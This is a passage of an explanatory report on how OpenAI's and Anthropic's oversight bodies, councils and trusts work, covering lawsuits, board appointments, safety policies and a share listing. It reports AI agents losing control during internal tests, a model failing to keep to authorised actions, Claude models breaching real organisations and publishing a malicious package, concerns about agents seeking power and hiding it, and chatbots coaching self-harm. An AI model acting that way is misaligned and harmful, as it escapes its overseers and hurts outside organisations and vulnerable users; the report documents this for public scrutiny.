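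OpenAI paused again in September, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. In an essay at the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that this had come "at a real competitive cost", and that they often made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

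It is not publicly known who decided to shelve the model weeks before its launch, so this costly decision is not clear evidence that the safety committee works. The committee may have ordered it, the executives may have decided on their own and told the committee afterwards, or both may have agreed at once. By then, Altman had his own reasons to be careful, including several investigations and a planned stock market listing.

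### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. He helped develop the standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the foundation said that in that role he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

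Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both the foundation's and the company's boards, but the foundation's announcement makes him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The difference matters because OpenAI needed a second director who served the foundation alone. California's version of the requirement specifies a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. But Delaware's version requires only that two directors serve the foundation alone, and even the critics behind the *OpenAI Report Card*, published that October, agree that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. They call it the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards.

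Christiano does not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control to an acceptable level. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these are subjective estimates. He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all AI research themselves, which could make them much more capable within months. Companies also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which he thinks could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He writes that public evidence from recent incidents suggests this danger is more than theoretical.

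He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has so far given outsiders very little they can verify.

His appointment is still good evidence that OpenAI wanted, or at least accepted, a committee member who would ask difficult questions. He understands how the company trains its models, so managers would find it hard to reassure him with a vague summary. The critics suspect a public relations move because he was appointed during an uproar. Both could be true, since a company trying to repair its reputation may appoint someone who will later make trouble for it. If he resigned in protest, OpenAI would be worse off than if it had never appointed him.

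### The coalition's criticisms

Not For Private Gain called the 2025 restructuring a major loss for the public, so it is hardly a neutral judge. But when it reviewed each commitment in September 2026, it gave OpenAI credit where it thought the company had complied. For example, it counted the committee's power to halt releases as a commitment kept, because of Kolter's testimony.

#### Time and staff

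The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, to work on grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

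It makes sense for the company's engineers to do the safety research Taylor was asked about, but supervising them also takes work. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the July attack, and the committee's handful of members, who have other jobs, can't examine a record of that size themselves. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely on the company's explanation of what went wrong.

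Under the California agreement, the company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much that is, the foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, that is at least partly because the foundation's board has not insisted on them.

#### Overlapping boards

The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but mostly the same people run both, so most of the foundation's board members would be dismissing themselves. The coalition also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI among the ten in office before Christiano arrived. D'Angelo runs Quora, a large OpenAI customer, and Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards on 21 July, lead financial companies that are also OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo,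 Altman and Brockman personally owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI could reply that the overlap does less harm than it seems, because on safety the directors owe the same duty to the mission on either board. Shared directors also know the business, while the 2023 board, by its own members' account, suffered badly from not knowing what was going on. These are decent arguments as long as everybody agrees that a decision concerns safety. But when that is in dispute, a director whose company depends on OpenAI's products has a reason to call the decision a commercial matter. OpenAI's own board also decides which of its directors count as independent.

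When CalMatters asked in October 2025 how OpenAI would protect the foundation's independence, the company did not respond. The foundation later offered a general defence when it announced Christiano, saying that the attorneys general had helped to strengthen its governance and that it was better off with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

#### Two safety frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remained in effect, but the coalition argues that the company made the weaker of the two documents the one that carries legal risk.

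According to the coalition's comparison, the older framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level in certain fields until it has suitable safeguards, and to work with outside testers. The newer one doesn't require OpenAI to stop development and provides only that it "may" seek outside input. The older framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers released models.

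That last difference is the most serious, because the July attack came from internal tests. Lawyers naturally promise less in a document that can lead to fines, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI intends to break its stricter promises. But if it did break them during internal testing, SB 53 might not help much. OpenAI has since asked California's governor to strengthen the law, including with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

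#### The missing report

The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and news outlets do not seem to have covered one in the weeks after the deadline.

The coalition wanted the report to explain what the committee knew before the July attack, when it had delayed or stopped a model, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asked whether the foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief had told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner. The company could answer most of this without revealing anything useful to hackers or competitors. A dated list of the committee's decisions, with a sentence explaining each, would tell the public much more than Kolter's testimony did.

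### California sues

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack and similar incidents. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The state wants civil penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to remove the danger. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

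In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. It rejects the idea that AI systems simply went rogue, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those cases could range from trivial to alarming, so the number alone isn't enough to judge how dangerous the testing was.

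OpenAI's reports support part of this, since the company has admitted that it missed warnings and did not run its monitors, but they don't establish that it knowingly accepted the danger. Staff who see a strange message board and fail to understand it are making a different mistake from managers who understand it and carry on. The advice of 27 June probably matters most here, because by then responders had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and still let it continue.

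The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, and the complaint's introduction refers to them together as "OpenAI". The state may hold the foundation responsible for failing to supervise the company. It may also simply want any court order to bind the body that appoints the company's directors, which would make sense regardless of what the committee knew. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the 2025 agreement.

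OpenAI promised in the agreement to give the attorney general timely information and make senior managers available to meet his office every quarter. He now accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, OpenAI withheld information from an official with the power to demand it, and a part-time committee would have good reason to wonder how much the company was telling it.

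The complaint also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in the statement Christiano published when he joined the foundation's board, so the state appears to be quoting a director of the foundation it is suing.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They may find problems that the committee would otherwise miss. But evidence of what the committee knew in June and July would have to come from its minutes and its members' recollections. The public learned about the committee's two requests for delay because Kolter testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and California's lawyers may now be able to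 question him about what else the committee knew.

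## OpenAI's expert council on users' well-being

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI advises the company on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. Unlike the Safety and Security Committee, it cannot halt a release. Within months of joining in October 2025, its members objected to the company's plan to let the chatbot write erotica.

### The first lawsuits

In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025), they alleged that ChatGPT had coached him on methods of self-harm and that the company had put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o in 2024. The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had fed the paranoia of a 56-year-old Connecticut man before he killed his mother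 and himself.

OpenAI responded on 2 September by promising stronger protections for teenagers and people in distress by the end of the year. These would include parental controls and a way to notify parents if the system detected that their child was in acute distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT already directed suicidal users to crisis hotlines, but that OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police for privacy reasons.

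OpenAI also mentioned the council in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, saying it had begun convening the experts earlier that year. It later added that it had consulted many of them informally, for example on parental controls. If so, OpenAI did not start the council because of the Raine lawsuit, though it may well have formalized it sooner as a result.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also pressed OpenAI. On 5 September they wrote that the recent deaths were "unacceptable" and that neither OpenAI nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety. They had unusual leverage because they were still deciding whether to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, promised to address their concerns. OpenAI announced the council's members about two weeks before the attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring.

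More families sued that autumn. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven suits filed in California in early November, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and immediately alert a user's emergency contacts. In December the estate of the Connecticut man's mother sued OpenAI and Microsoft. That month 42 attorneys general warned the main AI companies about chatbots that flatter users, reinforce their delusions or encourage emotional dependence.

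### The members and their terms

The council began with eight members, mostly academics who study technology and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), David Bickham researches how social media affects young people, Mathilde Cerioli studies AI and child development, and Munmun De Choudhury uses computational methods to study mental health. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary is a psychologist who designs digital games for mental health. David Mohr works on technology for treating depression and anxiety. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, ran a large Californian health foundation and had advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit. Another founding member, Andrew Przybylski, is a professor of human behaviour and technology.

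None of the council's members specialised in suicide prevention, as Ars Technica pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. This was a strange omission after the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI's separate Global Physician Network did include clinicians in psychiatry and crisis intervention. Later in October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced inadequate responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI measured this reduction itself, against its own standard, and the figure doesn't show how many users came to less harm.

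Those clinicians helped decide how ChatGPT should answer someone in distress. OpenAI wanted the council to advise on its broader approach, including what a healthy relationship with an AI system looks like and how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. A suicide specialist would have been useful on the council too, since some of the most important questions are about which features to build.

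The members meet OpenAI's staff regularly, and the company has given one example of their influence. Before it launched parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their child might be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of these messages. This was practical help, like that of DeepMind's health panel, and OpenAI had little reason to resist it.

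OpenAI was clear about who has authority: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". This is honest and at least stops the company from blaming its advisers if something goes wrong, but it also means that OpenAI can ignore them.

The council's other terms are mostly unknown. Axon published its board's pay, confidentiality rules and promise of early consultation. OpenAI's announcement covers none of these. It also omits whether members have a right to see internal data or unreleased products, whether they may speak publicly, how long they serve and who can remove them. By June 2026 the announcement listed six members, and Przybylski and one other founding member were no longer among them. It did not explain why they had gone, so outsiders can't tell whether they left over a disagreement.

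### The plan to allow erotica

On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults. The council had met once. Altman had not warned the council or OpenAI's employees, and the timing annoyed some employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

The announcement was also a change for Altman. The Information recalled that an interviewer had previously asked him to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, and he replied that "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet".

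Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared it to how society treats R-rated films, protecting children while leaving adults free to choose, Fortune (2025) reported. Some employees were also uneasy about the existing ban, because people had once used similar reasoning to suppress LGBT content. These are reasonable arguments against banning erotica as such. But the most serious worry about erotic chatbots was that lonely people would become attached to them, since a chatbot, unlike a film, answers its user and remembers the conversation.

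OpenAI had run into problems with sexual content before. In early 2021, executives discovered that AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's technology, sometimes steered players into violent sexual scenes they hadn't asked for. OpenAI removed the game from its platform and banned erotic content later that year. In 2024 a group of employees and executives proposed several pornographic products, but colleagues objected that the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the proposals did not go ahead. This history comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article.

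### What the council advised

Altman had wanted to launch "adult mode" in December. That month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and said the company wanted to get better at predicting users' ages before then, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*.

OpenAI told the council that it was going ahead with erotic chats even though members had already expressed strong reservations. At a meeting in January they were "unanimous—and furious", the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter. They warned that the chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access them. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", and mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

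The Decoder describes this as a unanimous vote, but the Journal article doesn't mention a vote, and OpenAI would not have had to obey one. The company has not published the council's advice, so the public knows about the meeting from unnamed sources, who may have remembered the most dramatic remarks best.

The meeting shows that the members heard about at least one important product before its release. It is less clear whether they saw test results and error rates or just a presentation.

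In response, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that adult mode would produce smut rather than pornography. It would generate erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video. The company trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they needed people in their lives. It also had a plan to monitor the long-term effects.

These limits might have helped, but monitoring detects a harm after some users have suffered it. The company's own staff had also recognised the risk of dependence that concerned the advisers. Their list of risks included compulsive use, overreliance on the chatbot, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of offline relationships.

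### Telling minors from adults

The council's second concern was easier to quantify. OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, the Journal's sources said, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. Many of them would never have looked for erotica, but even a 1% error rate would have left about a million minors able to access it.

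OpenAI could have reduced the errors by treating anyone it was unsure about as a minor. More adults would then have had to prove their age, which is inconvenient and requires sharing personal documents or other sensitive information. Citing the Financial Times, Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* says adult mode would probably have required users to verify they were over 18. Proper verification would have kept out many of the teenagers the prediction system missed.

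The company said its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be completely foolproof. Both statements may be true, but few other companies had 100 million teenagers and children using their chatbot every week, so even a typical error rate could do a great deal of damage. Better age checks also would not have helped adults who became dependent on the chatbot.

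### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

In early March 2026 OpenAI delayed adult mode again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal (Android Authority, 2026). The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay. OpenAI still intended to launch the feature eventually.

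The Journal then published its account of the January meeting. On 26 March, after a report in the Financial Times, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. According to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), the company wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) adds that OpenAI thought there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject.

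The council had raised the question of attachment in January, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the advisers part of the credit for the decision. Several other people and problems were also pushing OpenAI in the same direction.

- Some investors saw little profit in the product compared with the damage it might do to OpenAI's reputation and its relations with regulators. The company was preparing for a possible stock market listing.
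- Employees questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their decision to leave.
- The engineers were finding the product hard to build. They had to teach models trained to avoid explicit content to produce it, while filtering out illegal or harmful material.
- Executives were cutting projects outside the main business, and OpenAI announced the closure of its Sora video generator that same week.

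Legal pressure probably mattered as well. Plaintiffs and attorneys general were already accusing OpenAI of encouraging emotional dependence, and an erotic chatbot would have given them an obvious new example.

The order of events suggests that the council's private advice was not enough by itself to change the company's plans. OpenAI knew about the members' reservations when it decided to go ahead, and it still planned to launch after they all objected in person. Employees had stopped similar ideas in 2024, when there was no council. The advice may have had more effect in March, once investors and the public could read that the company's own experts feared a "sexy suicide coach", but they could read this only because someone had talked to a newspaper.

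The council most likely strengthened a case that staff and investors were already making. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up, since Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, while the doubtful investors expected little from it. Dropping a profitable and popular product after the council objected would be much better evidence of the council's influence.

### The teen version and the states' lawsuits

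On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. It restricts content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex more tightly, and the chatbot isn't allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Parents with linked accounts get alerts in some high-risk situations but can't read the conversations. OpenAI still has to work out which users are teenagers, which was one of the main difficulties with adult mode.

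Elgan argues that the launch proves OpenAI could make ChatGPT less harmful for adults and chooses not to. The argument is partly fair. Adults have a good claim to read things that a 13-year-old shouldn't, but it is harder to see why they need a chatbot that hints at having feelings for them. The council exists to answer this sort of question, but what its members said about it isn't publicly known.

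In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media concluded that the teen version of ChatGPT was not safe enough. The group's tests had found flaws in the safeguards, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product.

A week later, on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT encourages self-harm, reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence, and that the company misled the public about the chatbot's safety. Several also object that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children under 13, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Florida had brought a similar case against OpenAI and Altman in June.

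The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT treats young users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want to recover the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed, and to stop it developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they share human values. No court has found the allegations to be true. OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits making related claims.

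OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, an Associated Press report, notes that the incidents in the complaints may all predate the teen version. The states say it is far from clear that the current product is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's tests lend some support to that claim.

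## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from its founding to the stock market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, to whom its executives answer. OpenAI's well-being council, by contrast, can only advise executives on products. The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and the trust now shares power with the founders, who have a majority of the ordinary votes through a special share.

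### What the trust was for

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders put an early version of the trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for Anthropic's first big funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to look for weaknesses in the design.

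When Anthropic announced the finished trust in September 2023, it explained that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain with the company for better terms, although it would suffer much of the harm if a model caused a disaster. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and Anthropic thought AI's externalities might be larger than those of any earlier technology.

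Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). The directors of a PBC balance the shareholders' interests against the public's, but ordinarily the shareholders still choose those directors. The trust was meant to make most of Anthropic's directors accountable to someone other than the shareholders.

Anthropic expected the trustees to get involved in rare and extreme decisions, not in everyday business, where it thought safety and profit usually went together. It gave the example of a future model that might be catastrophically dangerous. In that case, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test the model carefully instead of rushing to be first.

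### The 2023 design

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, a method Morley and colleagues compare to that of a hospital's directors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new members, but the trustees make the final choice.

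The trust's power comes from a special type of share, called Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. At first the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic chose a gradual increase because it wanted time to correct mistakes and thought that a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

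The share also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions, but not to a veto over them. Under a separate agreement, they can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work whose burden clearly far outweighs its benefit. Most advisory bodies have much weaker rights to information. The agreement also lets the trustees ask for money to hire experts, which part-time overseers badly need.

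The trustees cannot give orders to anyone at Anthropic. In late 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, even after it had chosen a majority of the board (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). But the directors can, so the trustees' influence depends on whom they elect.

#### Changing the trust without the trustees

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to fix it if it went wrong. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust.

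1. The trustees and the shareholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trustees can elect a majority of the directors.
3. A large enough majority of the shareholders approves the change, whether or not the trustees agree.

Anthropic called the third a "failsafe". The required majority would grow as the trust gained power, on the theory that by then the company would know what worked and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not give percentages in its announcement.

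The failsafe is defensible because five trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue a cause of their own, and without it nobody could change the arrangement over their objection. But a trust meant to resist investors is weaker if enough investors can rewrite its rules. How much weaker depends on the size of the majority required and on who holds the shares.

### Slow appointments and the charge of powerlessness

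The trustees were slow to use their new powers. In May 2024 they chose their first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. Under the timetable at the time, they could have elected three of the five directors by that November, but they did not choose a second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, until May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House, followed in February 2026.

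The trustees had chosen a majority of the board, four of its seven members, only that April, when they picked Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. This was well within the four years Anthropic had promised, but about 17 months after the trust could first have had a majority.

Meanwhile, critics questioned whether the trust had any power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the details of the trust and that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The essay concluded that Anthropic had not shown the public that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

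Defenders answered that a few months is a reasonable time to find the right director. They also thought the critics were reasoning from first principles about a subject that lawyers and board members know from long practice. The time needed for a search may explain the first vacancy, but it doesn't explain one that lasted more than a year. The defenders also didn't answer the complaint about secrecy, which was reasonable because people will want to read a legal structure that a company asks them to rely on.

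The critics' title claimed more than their evidence supported, though. A right that a large majority of shareholders can take away still has some value, because assembling that majority takes time, may fail, and would embarrass the company. The trust had also started to elect directors.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, though she said Anthropic considered stability very important.

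Israel's answer was more convincing then than it would be now. The trust elected one of the five directors, and that director could not have dismissed anyone alone. The trustees still have to work through directors who also owe duties to the shareholders, which makes a sudden dismissal less likely. But four directors who agree can now vote out a chief executive, as four did at OpenAI.

### Who the trustees are

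The first trustees came mostly from charities and research organisations. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research institute. Neil Buddy Shah, who chaired the trust, and Kanika Bahl ran organisations that work on health and poverty. Zach Robinson was the interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Paul Christiano was the only career researcher on keeping AI systems under control.

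Matheny and Christiano left within the first year, leaving the trust with three members until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. (Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.) In January 2026 the trustees chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had helped lead a California working group on advanced AI, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Bahl and Robinson left at the same time. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, has since become a trustee.

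When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah said the company needed people who understood geopolitical competition and governments' growing use of AI. This is a reasonable priority for a company that has fought with the Pentagon over how the military may use Claude. Bernanke has also seen how a crisis develops when experts' models turn out to be wrong.

Nobody has really replaced Christiano. A professor of business ethics who posts as spokeydoke noticed this in *spokeydoke's Shortform*, and thought the trustees better represented foreign policy and economic disruption than the danger of losing control of AI. The professor added that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. So Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but that won't help him much in evaluating a 200-page report on whether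 a model hid its abilities during a test. The trustees could use their right to resources to hire someone who can.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy loses its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. A version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

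The company now publishes plans for improving its safeguards and reports on the risks of its models. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and in 2026 Anthropic had less reason than in 2023 to expect the others to stop. However, the pledge was most valuable when it would be hard to keep, since a company that is ahead of everyone else can pause without losing much.

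Under the previous version, changes to the policy needed the approval of the board, which had to consult the trust first, but the trustees had no vote. They had influence mostly through the directors they had chosen, Kreps, Hastings and Liddell. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

When all six directors vote, the board needs four votes to approve a policy. The trust's three directors could therefore have blocked the new policy by all voting against it, so at least one of them must have supported it unless some directors did not vote. Liddell had been on the board for less than two weeks, and it would have been hard to oppose the chief executive on a first decision.

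The trustees' advice isn't publicly known. They may have thought the old pledge would do more harm than good. The trust's purpose is responsible development, which doesn't settle whether to pause when a less careful competitor won't, and trustees can sincerely disagree about that. But this was the clearest conflict so far between a safety commitment and Anthropic's competitive position, and the people the trust had chosen did not prevent the company from dropping the pledge.

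Google's executives deleted their weapons pledge without asking anyone outside management. Anthropic's executives had to tell the trustees before making their change, and needed support from a director they had not picked. That is a better procedure, but both companies gave up their strictest promises as competition increased.

The trust's role under the new policy also looks modest. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* describes how reviewers' comments on a risk report go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who give final approval. The company then shares the approved report and the comments with the board and the trust. The trustees can learn that a reviewer disagreed, but only after the report has been approved. They could then raise the matter with the directors or start replacing them, which is a slow way to respond to one report.

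### The test incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests that the company had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

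On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped running hacking tests with outside systems and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The pause delayed that training and gave competitors time to catch up. Nothing public shows whether the trustees or the directors asked for the pause, or whether the executives decided on it themselves and informed them.

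By then the trust had chosen most of Anthropic's directors, so those directors had the votes to order a pause as well as the duty to supervise the company. The trustees' broad right to information let them ask how Anthropic isolated its tests from the internet, but it helped only if they asked. They could reasonably answer that no board checks the network settings of a test, but it is the board's job to ask whether anyone does, and two of the largest AI companies made similar mistakes that spring and summer.

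#### The safety and risk committee

By October the board had a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The trust chose both of them.

Narasimhan is a sensible member, because a drug company must test a medicine and persuade a regulator that it is safe enough before selling it. But he also has Novartis to run, and neither member is an AI researcher. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an explicit right to halt a release, but in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that Anthropic's prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board.

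The board could still step in, since it has general authority over the company, but only if someone brings it the decision before the model is released. After that, directors can only argue about future releases.

### The listing and its five kinds of share

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. It sold shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and trading was due to begin on 19 November, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

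Anthropic's seven founders each owned a small part of the company before it sold shares to the public. Dario Amodei's stake was about 2%, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* calls one of the smallest for any founding chief executive who had taken a company public in recent decades. With ordinary shares, the founders could easily be outvoted, even together.

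In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes five classes of shares that separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
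| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

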